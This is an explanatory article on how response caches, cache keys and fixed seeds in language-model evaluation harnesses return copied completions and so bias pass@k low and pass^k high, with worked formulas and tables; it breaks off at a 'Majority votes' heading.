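# Caching sampled model outputs in AI evaluations: how reused completions distort pass@k and repeated-trial estimates

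## Sampling, memoization and repeated trials

In language model evaluation, response caching means storing the text a model produced for a request and returning it when the same request is sent again. This saves money and time, and it lets a researcher rerun an experiment and get the same result. Caching becomes a problem when an evaluator repeats a request to see how the model's answers vary. The cache may return copies of the first answer, and the scoring does not distinguish them from new samples.

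A completion is one text a language model produces in response to a request. A harness is the software that sends benchmark questions to a model, collects the completions and scores them. A trial, or repeat, is one attempt at one question. In some harnesses, an epoch is a full round of repeats. A fresh draw is a completion newly sampled from the model.

### How a model draws a completion

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The sampling software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. The loop stops at an end marker, a length limit, or a string the evaluator has chosen. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained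 on Code*, tested an early code-writing model called Codex on short Python functions. They cut each completion off where a new function or class began, because the model would otherwise have kept writing more of them.

Temperature controls how evenly the probability spreads over the tokens. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives:

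| Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one and the choice stops being random. Evaluators often also limit which tokens can be drawn. Chen and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different draw near the start can completely change the rest of the completion.

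The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same sequence, so repeating a request with the same seed gives the same completion, word for word, if the scores are also exactly the same. Evaluators treat draws from different seeds as independent. In practice, some hosted services don't let users set a seed, and small numerical differences between servers can change a completion even when the seed, or a temperature of zero, should have fixed it.

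### Memoization

Memoization, which programmers used long before language models, means storing a function's result for given inputs and returning it when those inputs recur. It goes back to Donald Michie, a machine intelligence researcher at Edinburgh who wanted programs to improve their own efficiency as they ran. In *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning*, Michie (1968) proposed a facility for rote learning as a simple way to do this.

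Robin Popplestone wrote the routines that Michie used. Popplestone (1998), in *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning*, summarized the article thirty years later and quoted its main passages. Michie gave every function a "rule part", which computes the answer, and a "rote part", which is a lookup table. Each time the machine computes an answer by rule, it adds an entry to the table. His example was the factorial function, where factorial(3) = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. One line of code attached a table of at most 100 entries to it and named equality as the test for whether a new input matched an old one. (In a response cache the matching test falls to the cache key, the subject of the next section.)

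Michie justified this with what he called a mathematical truism, that a function is distinct from the means of finding its value, so a machine may either compute the value or look it up. The argument holds only if the function has a single value for each input. Computer scientists call this property referential transparency. A call is referentially transparent if a programmer can replace it with its value without changing what the program does. For example, 6 can replace factorial(3) anywhere in a program. Functions like this, whose results depend only on their inputs and which have no side effects, are called pure.

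Memoizing a die roll can change a program's results. Suppose a program rolls a die twice and adds the results. The total ranges from 2 to 12, with a mean of 7 and a variance of about 5.8. If the roll is memoized and the first call produces a 4, the second call returns the same 4, so the program doubles one roll instead of adding two. Over many runs, each starting with an empty cache, the mean is still 7, but odd totals never occur and the variance doubles to about 11.7. The program doesn't crash, and someone who checked only the mean would miss the error.

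A sampled completion is a random draw, but parts of the process that produces it are pure functions. Computing the next token's probabilities from a text is one, apart from numerical noise, so storing the result is harmless. The completion is also a pure function of the request and the seed together. Memoization replaces a random draw with a constant only when the software treats the completion as a function of the request alone.

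*Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports a small demonstration in which a model at temperature 1.0 had to choose a number between 1 and 1000. Without a cache, two calls returned 92 and 747. With a cache that replays its stored answers from the start on each call, the next call returned 131, and the call after that began with 131 again. The paper describes the common design, found in the LangChain framework, as storing one response per prompt, which applies Michie's table to a random process.

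### Why evaluators repeat trials

A single trial of a question yields only a success or a failure, which gives little information about a model that solves the question some of the time. Let p be the probability that one fresh draw succeeds. On three of the example problems printed by Chen and colleagues, the 12-billion-parameter Codex had p = 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A single attempt at the second problem will usually fail, making the problem look out of reach. A single attempt at the third will almost always fail, so it will rarely distinguish Codex from a model with no chance of solving the problem. Repeated trials let an evaluator tell these cases apart. They are even more necessary when looking for rare failures, since a fault that occurs once in several hundred attempts is unlikely to appear in a handful.

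Evaluators may also repeat trials because they want to measure success over several attempts. Codex solved 28.8% of its 164 test problems with one sample each, and with 100 samples per problem, at least one was right for 70.2%. If software can check the answers, as unit tests check code, the larger figure is a success rate a user could obtain. That figure can overstate a model's ability when answers are easy to guess. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 samples per problem on a set of mathematics questions and found that Meta's Llama-3-70B got at least one right answer on 97% of them. Listing the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training set, without reading the question, covered 73%.

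### pass@k and pass^k

The metric behind those figures is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. For a question with success chance p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A stricter companion, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the probability that all k independent attempts succeed:

pass^k = p^k.

The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on the use. A programmer who can test ten candidate programs and keep the one that works cares about pass@10. A company that lets a model handle refunds unattended cares whether it gets the same case right every time, which is closer to pass^10. When k = 1, both equal p.

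Nobody knows p, so evaluators estimate both quantities from n recorded trials of which c succeeded. The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to run exactly k attempts per question and report the share of questions with at least one success. This is right on average, but it has high variance, and Chen and colleagues proposed running more trials than k and using all of them. They took n = 200 for values of k up to 100. Their estimator for one question is

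1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and counts as zero when b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial failed. Counting the groups in which every trial succeeded gives the matching estimator for pass^k:

C(c, k) / C(n, k).

With n = 5 trials, c = 2 successes and k = 2, there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs of trials. Three pairs contain two failures, six contain one success and one failure, and one contains two successes. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, and the estimate of pass^2 is 1/10 = 0.1.

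A simpler method skips the counting and substitutes c/n = 0.4 for p in the definitions, which gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 for pass@2 and 0.4² = 0.16 for pass^2. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. For example, when n = 3, k = 2 and p = 0.5, the true pass@2 is 0.75. Averaged over the possible values of c, the counting estimator gives exactly 0.75 and the shortcut gives 0.67. They explain that the shortcut amounts to drawing k trials from the pool of n *with replacement*, so the same completion can be drawn twice and counted as two attempts.

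Why the counting estimator is unbiased takes only a few lines. If the n trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then c follows a binomial distribution. The expected value of the all-failure share is

Σ_i [C(n−i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i).

The three binomial coefficients simplify to C(n−k, i). Taking (1−p)^k outside the sum leaves the total probability of a binomial distribution over n−k trials, which is 1, so the expected share is (1−p)^k. This also follows without algebra, because the trials are independent. Each group of k trials fails completely with probability (1−p)^k, and averaging over the groups doesn't change the expected value. The same reasoning gives p^k for the all-success share.

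The best sampling temperature depends on k. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attributed this to the greater diversity of samples at high temperature, since pass@k requires only one correct answer among the k samples. The higher temperature must be raising p on some hard questions where it was very small, while lowering it somewhat on easy ones.

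### What the estimators assume

Both estimators assume that, for a fixed question, the trials are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p. The probability of any particular sequence of successes and failures is then a product with a factor of p for each success and 1 − p for each failure.

Trials need to be independent only given the question. Trials pooled across questions are dependent because the benchmark's questions differ in difficulty. If an evaluator picks one of the three Codex problems above at random and tries it twice, the chance that the first attempt succeeds is the average of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, or about 0.36. If it does succeed, the chance that the second succeeds is about 0.78, because the first success is strong evidence that the problem was the easy one. This dependence does no harm as long as the evaluator computes the metric for each question and then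 averages. Averaging the success rates first would greatly overstate pass@10. Putting the average of 0.36 into the formula gives 0.99, while the true average pass@10 over the three problems is about 0.63.

Several things can break the assumption. The provider may update the model halfway through a run, which changes p. A harness may show the model its earlier failed answer before the next attempt, so later attempts are revisions of earlier ones. Or a cache may return the first completion again, so the second result always matches the first, and the chance of two successes is p, while the formula gives p².

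Identical completions can still come from separate trials. Dai and colleagues note that independence does not imply uniqueness, and two fresh draws at a low temperature, or two fresh answers to a question with a one-word answer, will often match exactly. Yona and colleagues point out that k repeated samples typically contain far fewer than k distinct answers. A completion is a new trial if it was freshly sampled, but the text alone does not always show whether it was.

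### Prompt caches and response caches

Evaluators don't need to turn off prompt caching, a feature offered by model providers, to keep repeated samples independent. When a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token, known as keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. A prompt cache stores these results for the opening stretch of a prompt. When another request begins with the same tokens, the server loads the stored results instead of computing them again, then generates the output as usual.

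OpenAI's developer documentation explains that the model generates a new response from the cached prefix, and that "identical requests are not guaranteed to produce identical outputs." Anthropic's *Prompt caching* promises a response identical to the one the user would have received without the feature. This means that caching leaves the sampling unchanged, so a second request can still get a different answer from the first. *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, by Gu, Li and colleagues, explains why caching a prefix has no effect on the output. In a typical language model, each token depends only on the tokens before it, so the stored results for a prefix are the same as those the network would compute again, whatever text follows. This computation is the pure part of the process, and storing its results is memoization in Michie's sense.

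Prompt caching is nearly ideal for repeated trials, since every trial of a question sends the same prompt. OpenAI calculates that, for most of its recent models, processing a shared prefix across ten requests costs 2.15 times the ordinary price of processing it once, compared with ten times without caching. Prompts must meet a minimum length to qualify, which is 1,024 tokens on those models. Anthropic warns that a cache entry becomes available only once the first response has begun, so a harness that launches all its repeats at once may miss the discount. The evaluator still pays for every output token, because the model still has to produce them.

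A response cache stores finished completions and, on a hit, returns one without running the model, so no new sampling takes place. It often sits on the evaluator's own machine, inside the harness or a library the harness uses, so the provider's documentation does not apply to it. Tests from outside can distinguish response caching from prompt caching, which reuses only the computation done on the prompt. In autumn 2024, Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers by timing replies to see whether they came back faster when the server had already seen a similar prompt. To isolate prompt caching, they sent prompts that shared a long beginning with an earlier prompt but ended differently. A response cache could not have sped up these replies, but eight providers still replied faster.

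## How the cache key decides whether a repeat is a new draw

A response cache identifies each request by a cache key, a short string computed from the request. If two keys match, the second request gets the first one's completion. The contents of the key therefore determine whether five repeats of a question yield five new draws or five copies of one. Even a key that includes everything the evaluator sent to the model can give every repeat the same entry, because the repeated requests may be identical.

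### One question asked five times

Suppose a harness sends a model the same programming question five times at temperature 1, one request after another, starting with an empty cache. Each request consists of a model name, the prompt, the temperature and a length limit. The cache serializes the request by writing these fields as one string in a fixed order. It then hashes the string with a function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. Two texts always have the same fingerprint if they are identical, and almost never otherwise.

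The cache looks up the first fingerprint and finds nothing, which is a miss. The harness then calls the model, which samples a completion, and the cache stores that completion under the fingerprint. The second request has the same fields, so it produces the same string and the same fingerprint. The lookup is now a hit, and the cache returns the stored completion without a call to the model. The remaining three requests also hit the cache and return the same completion.

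```
cache = {}

function ask(request):
    key = sha256(serialize(request))
    if key not in cache:
        cache[key] = sample_from_model(request)   # runs once
    return cache[key]                             # runs five times

results = []
repeat 5 times:
    completion = ask({model, prompt, temperature: 1, max_tokens: 500})
    results.append(score(completion))             # 1 = success, 0 = failure
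```

The list `results` has five entries, but nothing in it shows that the model ran only once. Let m be the number of fresh draws behind the n recorded trials. Here n = 5 and m = 1, so the number of successes c can only be 0 or 5. If the model solves this question 40% of the time, five fresh draws would all succeed or all fail in only about 9% of runs.

OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, documents a cache of this kind in *Response Caching*, which users can switch on. The cache hashes the whole request body, including the temperature, and returns stored responses "verbatim regardless of stochastic parameters like `temperature`." Having the temperature in the key prevents a request at 0.2 from getting a completion sampled at 1, but two identical requests at 1 have the same key, so the second can get the first one's stored completion instead of a new draw.

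The number of fresh draws can also depend on timing. If two identical requests reach OpenRouter before it has stored the first response, both miss the cache and go to the model. A harness that sends all five repeats at once may get five fresh draws, while the same harness limited to one request at a time gets one. Entries also expire, by default after 300 seconds. If one pass through the benchmark takes ten minutes, a harness that finishes each pass before starting the next will get fresh draws because every entry will have expired, but one that sends each question five times in a row will get copies.

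Some harnesses look up a whole list of requests before sending any of them to the model. If the cache is empty, five identical requests all miss and produce five fresh draws. The cache stores these under one key, so each overwrites the last. When the evaluator reruns the experiment, all five lookups return the final completion, so the rerun has m = 1 instead of reproducing the first run's five draws. *LM Base Class*, in the widely used open-source lm-evaluation-harness, works in this order but skips the lookup for sampled requests because, according to a comment in the code, repeats would otherwise be identical.

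A key can also be too narrow or too broad in ways unrelated to repeats. OpenRouter treats two requests as different if their fields are in a different order, or if only one states a default setting. These unnecessary misses cost money but don't distort the statistics, because each one only produces another fresh draw. An unwanted hit is worse because it returns the answer to a different request. For example, a tutorial for DSPy, a framework for building programs out of model calls, shows how to write a custom key from the message text alone. With that key, a question sent to a second model returns the first model's cached answer.

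### Putting the seed in the key

The key in the five-request example leaves out the random numbers used in sampling. If a seed generates those numbers, the key can include the seed.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one way to make the seed determine the draws. SGLang is an open-source program for running language models on one's own hardware. For each token i in the vocabulary, it uses the seed to generate a noise value from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution. One can compute such a value as

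g_i = −ln(−ln u_i),

where u_i is a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. The program then picks the token with the largest value of z_i / T + g_i, where z_i is the token's score and T the temperature.

The earlier toy vocabulary has scores of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1. If a seed gives u = 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the noise values are −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. Adding these to the scores gives totals of 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so the sampler picks the second token. Another seed might give u = 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, with totals of 2.67, 1.37 and 2.25, so the sampler picks the first token. Over many seeds, it picks the three tokens 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, which matches the temperature formula.

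This works because −ln u_i is an exponential waiting time with a mean of 1. Picking the largest z_i / T + g_i is the same as dividing each waiting time by exp(z_i / T) and picking the shortest. When exponential waiting times are independent, the probability that a given one is shortest is its rate divided by the sum of the rates. The rate for token i is exp(z_i / T), which gives the temperature formula.

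Michie's lookup table is then valid for completions, apart from numerical noise, as long as the key holds both the request and the seed. Five repeats with seeds 1 to 5 have different keys, so they all miss the cache on the first run and the model produces five new draws. If the evaluator runs the experiment again the next day, all five hit the cache and return the same completions. The second run needs no model calls, and the caching doesn't reduce m.

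Where a hosted service doesn't accept a seed, the harness can put the number of the repeat in the key instead:

```
key = sha256(serialize(request, repeat_index))
```

The harness uses the repeat index to label the cached result but doesn't send it to the model, so the provider's random generator still does the sampling. The first request for repeat 3 returns a random completion, which the cache stores and returns for later requests with the same key. To the rest of the program, this is indistinguishable from a function with a hidden seed. *Caching*, from the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, lists the epoch number as part of the cache key for this reason.

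The trial index belongs in the cache key, not the prompt. Adding "attempt 3" to the end of the question would also change the hash and force a cache miss, but the model would then answer a slightly different question on each trial, possibly with a different chance of success.

Each trial that the evaluator wants to count separately also needs a new index. Suppose an evaluator runs repeats 1 to 5 and then runs five more. If the harness starts numbering from 1 again, the second batch is a copy of the first, so the pooled data have n = 10 and m = 5. Numbering the new trials 6 to 10 avoids this.

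### Sending the same seed every time

An evaluator can also get copies without a cache. If five repeats carry the same seed and the service uses it, the model computes the same completion five times, and the evaluator pays for all five but has only one new draw.

SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* has an example that sends "Tell me a joke" at temperature 0.8 with a list of seeds, and each seed gives a different but reproducible joke. This reproducibility causes trouble in an evaluation when a researcher writes a fixed seed into a configuration file so that others can reproduce the result, and the harness copies that seed into every request. Repeated trials of the same prompt then return the same completion.

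The seed may also be a default that the researcher never chose. vLLM, another open-source program for running models, uses a seed of 0 unless the user changes it, so results stay the same from one run to the next even above temperature zero. The seed sets the random number generator's state at the start of a run, so repeats within that run use successive parts of the random sequence and can differ. But a script that restarts vLLM for each trial also restarts the sequence, and may record the same completion every time.

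The two faults can combine. The table shows what happens to five repeats under different set-ups, assuming that the service uses any seed it receives and that requests go out one at a time.

| Set-up | Fresh draws | Model calls, first run | Model calls, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cache, no seed | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No cache, same seed in every request | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Key holds the request only, no seed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
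| Key holds the request and repeat index, no seed | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Key holds the request and repeat index, same seed in every request | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Key holds the request, different seed in every request | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the fifth row, the cache works correctly. All five lookups miss and the model runs five times, but the fixed seed makes the completions identical. The setup in the last row fixes both faults because the seed is sent in the request and the key covers the whole request.

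A response cache and a seed fixed on the server can look the same to a user, because either would return identical completions for a repeated prompt. In *Temperature in the API*, a post on the user forum of the AI company SambaNova, Mislav reported that a small Llama model returned the same response every time to "write me a poem" at temperature 1, and concluded that the service was caching responses. Another user with the same problem proposed a seed parameter that would let users make the output random or fixed. The company replied that it had identified the issue and was working on a fix, but did not name the cause.

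### Random functions that keep their first value

In some programs, returning the first random value every time is the correct behavior. In a probabilistic programming language, a program describes a random process, and each run draws one sample from it. Church, a probabilistic programming language first presented in 2008, has a built-in operator, `mem`, that memoizes a random function.

*Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012) gives a coin version of the memoized die roll. The expression `(= (flip) (flip))` flips a coin twice and tests whether the results match. They match with probability 0.5, or with probability 1 if `flip` is memoized.

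The textbook chapter *Generative models* explains why a programmer would want memoization. Its example program assigns each person a random eye color of blue, green or brown, then looks up Bob's color, Alice's, and Bob's again. Bob's color can change between the first lookup and the third unless the program uses `mem`, which stores the color drawn the first time and reuses it.

Another example in the chapter needs both behaviors. Players compete in a series of tug-of-war matches. Each player has a randomly drawn strength and, in each match, a 25% chance of being lazy and pulling with half that strength. The program memoizes strength so that a player keeps the same value throughout the series, but it leaves laziness unmemoized because that has to vary from match to match.

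Evaluators repeat trials to estimate p, the chance that the model solves a question. This chance stays the same across trials, but the outcomes vary, and evaluators need that variation to estimate p. Reusing a cached outcome for later trials removes it.

Goodman and colleagues formally define a function memoized with `mem` as if the program had drawn a value for every possible input when it created the function. A real implementation draws each value only when needed, but the results have the same distribution. A response cache keyed on the request alone likewise replaces a language model with a randomly drawn set of answers, one per request. Scoring that set five times gives five identical scores and no information about what another set from the same model would contain.

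Church programmers can also put an index in the key. *Generative models* defines a memoized function `flip-n`, which takes a number and returns the result of a coin flip. Flips 1, 12 and 47 are independent, and asking for flip 12 again returns the same result. A harness that includes the repeat number in its cache key uses the same construction.

Goodman and colleagues also describe an operator, `DPmem`, that sometimes reuses an old value and sometimes draws a new one. After *i* earlier calls with the same input, the next call is a fresh draw with probability *a* / (*a* + *i*), where *a* is a parameter, and otherwise repeats one of the earlier results, picked at random. At *a* = 0 this is ordinary memoization, and as *a* grows without limit the function stops reusing values. With *a* = 1, five calls with the same input contain on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.3, fresh draws.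 Real caches can also mix reused and fresh values when some entries expire or some requests overlap.

They argue that the right counterpart of purity for a random function is exchangeability, meaning the order of the calls doesn't affect the probabilities of the results. Five fresh draws are exchangeable, but so are five copies of one draw, because reordering identical items changes nothing. Checking for trends or drift across the five trials therefore won't reveal a problem with the copies. The estimators for pass@k and pass^k need independence, which is a stronger condition.

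One program may need some repeated model calls to return the same result and others to return a new draw. Dai and colleagues call these Repeatable and Independent. Their case study is a tool that repairs ambiguous programming problems by repeatedly proposing a new description and scoring it. The score for a given description should stay the same whenever the tool needs it again. The proposals must be independent, because the tool would never make progress if the cache kept returning its last failed proposal.

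### Temperature zero

At temperature zero, the model does not sample randomly, so the completion should depend only on the request. A cache keyed on the request would then leave the results unchanged, and repeated trials would add no information.

In practice, completions can still vary at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City." The other differences came later.

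The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A model's token scores come from very long sums. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently depending on the batch size. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and everything after that token may differ.

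Thinking Machines Lab found that the results of a matrix multiplication on a graphics processor changed with the batch size. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but when the lab ran the same multiplication 1,000 times, it got exactly the same numbers every time. The lab then rewrote the relevant operations to add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman completions came out identical. In a separate speed test, generating 1,000 short completions took 42 seconds with an improved version of this method, compared with 26 seconds normally.

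LMSYS found the same pattern with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one test, 50 trials produced 10 to 18 different outputs in normal mode, depending on the software component used, and only one output in deterministic mode.

A cache keyed on the request would have hidden this variation. It would have stored the first Feynman text and returned it 999 times, making the model appear deterministic. The stored text could have been any of the 80, with less than an 8% chance of being the most common one. For this question, the differences may not affect the score, since a grader would probably accept either birthplace. They matter more when a model reasons at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change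 the accuracy.

Caching distorts results most when the evaluator is measuring consistency. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted how often they gave the same answer at least nine times. At temperature 0.3, Llama-3-8B did so on 53% of questions and Llama-3.3-70B on 98%. At temperature 1, the figures were 11% and 94%. With a cache keyed on the request, all four figures would have been 100%. The study excluded closed commercial models partly because those services might contain caches that outsiders can't see.

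Rounding can also hide the fixed-seed fault. Five requests with the same seed at temperature 1 use the same random numbers, but a different batch size can alter the rounding enough to change a close choice between two tokens. The five texts may then differ from that token on, so a search for exact duplicates would miss the problem. They are still not five independent draws, because they were sampled with the same random numbers.

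A repeat index is a safer label in a cache key than a seed, because on an ordinary server the completion depends on the batch size as well as the request and the seed. The index identifies a particular call, including conditions the request doesn't specify, such as the server's load at the time. At temperature zero, variation between indexed calls comes from the server's workload, so it isn't equivalent to sampling from the model, and repeats sent at the same moment may share the same conditions.

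Switching to temperature zero in order to keep a simple cache changes what the evaluation measures. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared scores at temperature zero with the average over repeated samples at temperature 1. On the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 58.5% at temperature zero and averaged 31.8% over 128 samples. GPT-4-Turbo scored 89.6% at temperature zero and averaged 84.1% with sampling. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of mostly simpler open-ended requests, most of the models scored higher with sampling.

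## What copied completions do to pass@k and pass^k

Copied completions make the measured pass@k too low and the measured pass^k too high. A copy has the same result as the original, so repeating a failed completion adds no chance of success, and repeating a correct one makes the model look more consistent than it is. The size of the error depends on p, k and how many of the trials used fresh completions.

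### One draw behind every trial

Suppose a cache answers all n trials of a question with the same completion, and the scorer always gives the same text the same score. The number of successes c is then either 0 or n. If c = 0, every group of k trials fails completely, and the pass@k estimator, 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), equals 0. If c = n, no group fails completely and the estimator equals 1. The pass^k estimator, C(c, k) / C(n, k), takes the same two values. The original draw succeeds with probability p, so the expected value of both estimators is

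p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p,

whatever n and k are.

For a question with p = 0.2, the true pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.893, but the measured value averages 0.20. For a question with p = 0.9, the true pass^8 is 0.9⁸ = 0.430, but the measured value averages 0.90.

The shortfall in pass@k is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^k. It is zero when the model always or never solves the question. For k = 10, it peaks at about 0.70, when p is about 0.23. Copies therefore cause the largest errors on questions that the model solves some of the time. The excess in pass^k is p − p^k, which reaches the same peak when p is about 0.77.

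*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for customer-service agents. In its retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single trial, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. The task and database were the same in every trial, and only the sampled messages from the agent and the simulated customer varied. A cache that replayed the first conversation in full would have removed that variation and raised the expected pass^8 to about 61%.

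With full copies, a benchmark's expected score is the average of p over its questions, whatever the value of k. On the three Codex problems from the first section, the measured pass@10 would average 0.36, while the true figure is 0.63. Plotted against k, pass@k and pass^k give the same flat line. With fresh draws, pass@k rises with k and pass^k falls, unless the model solves each question either always or never. Copies make every question look as if the model always or never solves it. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that even a question with no recorded failures, or no recorded successes, may have a true success chance between zero and one.

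Copies can also change which settings or which model an evaluator prefers. With full copies, a pass@100 score only estimates pass@1, so a search for the best temperature would tend to settle on 0.2, which Chen and colleagues found best for pass@1, instead of 0.8, which they found best for pass@100. Similarly, suppose model A has a 0.3 chance of solving any question on each attempt, while model B always solves 40% of the questions and never solves the rest. The true pass@10 is 0.97 for A and 0.40 for B, but with full copies the expected scores are 0.30 and 0.40, so B would appear better.

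Caching also distorts comparisons with guessing, because a list of guesses doesn't go through the cache. In the test by Yona and colleagues, coverage was 97% for Llama-3-70B and 73% for the list of common answers. Bay and Yearick's *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) puts the model's single-attempt success rate at 48% on the same released data. If one completion had been copied 1,000 times per problem, the model's expected coverage would have been 48%, and it would have seemed worse than guessing without reading the question.

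### Several draws, each recorded several times

Often a cache lets some trials through to the model and copies the rest. Take m = 5 fresh draws, each recorded r = 4 times, which gives n = 20 trials. Let p = 0.2 and k = 5. If j of the five draws are correct, the record shows c = 4j successes. The number j follows a binomial distribution, so there are six cases:

| Correct draws j | Probability | Recorded successes c | Estimate of pass@5 |
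|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3277 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4096 | 4 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.2048 | 8 | 0.949 |
| 3 | 0.0512 | 12 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.0064 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 20 | 1 |

Weighting each estimate by its probability gives an expected value of 0.546, while the true pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672. The five original draws alone would have given an unbiased estimate.

The estimator goes wrong because it chooses k records without replacement and treats them as k separate draws, but when some records are copies, two of them can hold the same draw. Of the 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 records, only 1,024 (6.6%) include all five draws. A group of five records contains 3.6 distinct draws on average.

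This gives a general formula. Let D be the number of different draws in a randomly chosen group of k records. The group fails completely with probability (1 − p)^D, so

expected pass@k estimate = 1 − E[(1 − p)^D],

expected pass^k estimate = E[p^D],

where E is the average over all groups. D can't exceed k, so copying never raises the expected pass@k estimate above its true value and never lowers the expected pass^k estimate below it. When k = 1, D is always 1 and there is no bias. In the example above, a question with p = 0.8 has an expected pass^5 estimate of 0.454, against a true value of 0.328. The formula holds for any pattern of copying, provided that the cache doesn't choose what to copy according to the score.

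Even one extra copy of each draw causes much of the bias. With the same five draws, the expected pass@5 estimate is 0.576 if each appears twice and 0.546 if each appears four times. As the number of copies grows, the estimate approaches 0.522. At that limit, choosing records is equivalent to sampling the five draws with replacement, which is the biased shortcut that Chen and colleagues rejected.

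The estimator also accepts values of k that the data can't support. With 20 records, it produces an estimate for any k up to 20, although the records come from only five draws. The next table shows the expected pass@k estimate for p = 0.2 and n = 20.

| k | 20 fresh draws | 5 draws, 4 records each | 1 draw, 20 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.335 | 0.200 |
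| 5 | 0.672 | 0.546 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.654 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.672 | 0.200 |

At k = 20, the only possible group is the whole record, which contains all five draws, so the figure labeled pass@20 estimates pass@5.

### A random choice from a stored pool

Some caches store several completions for a request and return one at random. *Processor*, part of the documentation for the open-source response cache GPTCache, documents a function that does this. Repeated requests then return varied answers, but only from the stored completions.

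Suppose the pool holds m fresh draws, of which j are correct. Each request succeeds with probability j/m, and once the pool is fixed the requests are independent of one another. The pass@k estimator is then unbiased for

1 − (1 − j/m)^k,

which is the pool's pass@k, not the model's. If j = 0, every request fails, however many the evaluator sends. The probability of a pool with no correct completion is (1 − p)^m, so the expected pass@k can't exceed

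1 − (1 − p)^m.

If each fresh completion passes with probability p = 0.05 and the cache holds m = 10 independent completions, the expected pass@k cannot exceed 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401, while the true pass@100 is 0.994. Raising the number of trials from 100 to a million would only give a more precise estimate of the pass rate among those 10 completions.

If all m completions in the pool are correct, which happens with probability p^m, every trial drawn from it passes, so the expected pass^k also has a lower limit of p^m. With p = 0.9 and m = 10, that limit is about 0.349, while the true pass^k approaches zero as k grows.

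A pool of k completions still isn't enough for an accurate pass@k, because some requests return the same completion. With p = 0.05 and a pool of 100, the expected pass@100 is about 0.961, so all 100 attempts fail 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for fresh draws. The pool's ceiling on pass@k disappears if requests always have some chance of going to the model. GPTCache's *OpenAI Chat with Temperature* describes a setting that affects both which stored answer is chosen and how likely a request is to skip the cache.

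Bay and Yearick prove more generally that when attempts share a hidden success rate that varies between sessions, pass@k is always below the value given by the independent formula. In a random-pool cache, the hidden rate is j/m. Two requests return the same stored draw with probability 1/m, so the correlation between their scores is also 1/m, or 0.1 for a pool of ten. For ordinary sampling, Bay and Yearick estimated a correlation of about 0.0007 from five sessions of 256 attempts per problem with a small Llama model, so treating fresh draws as independent was a good approximation there.

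### Majority votes

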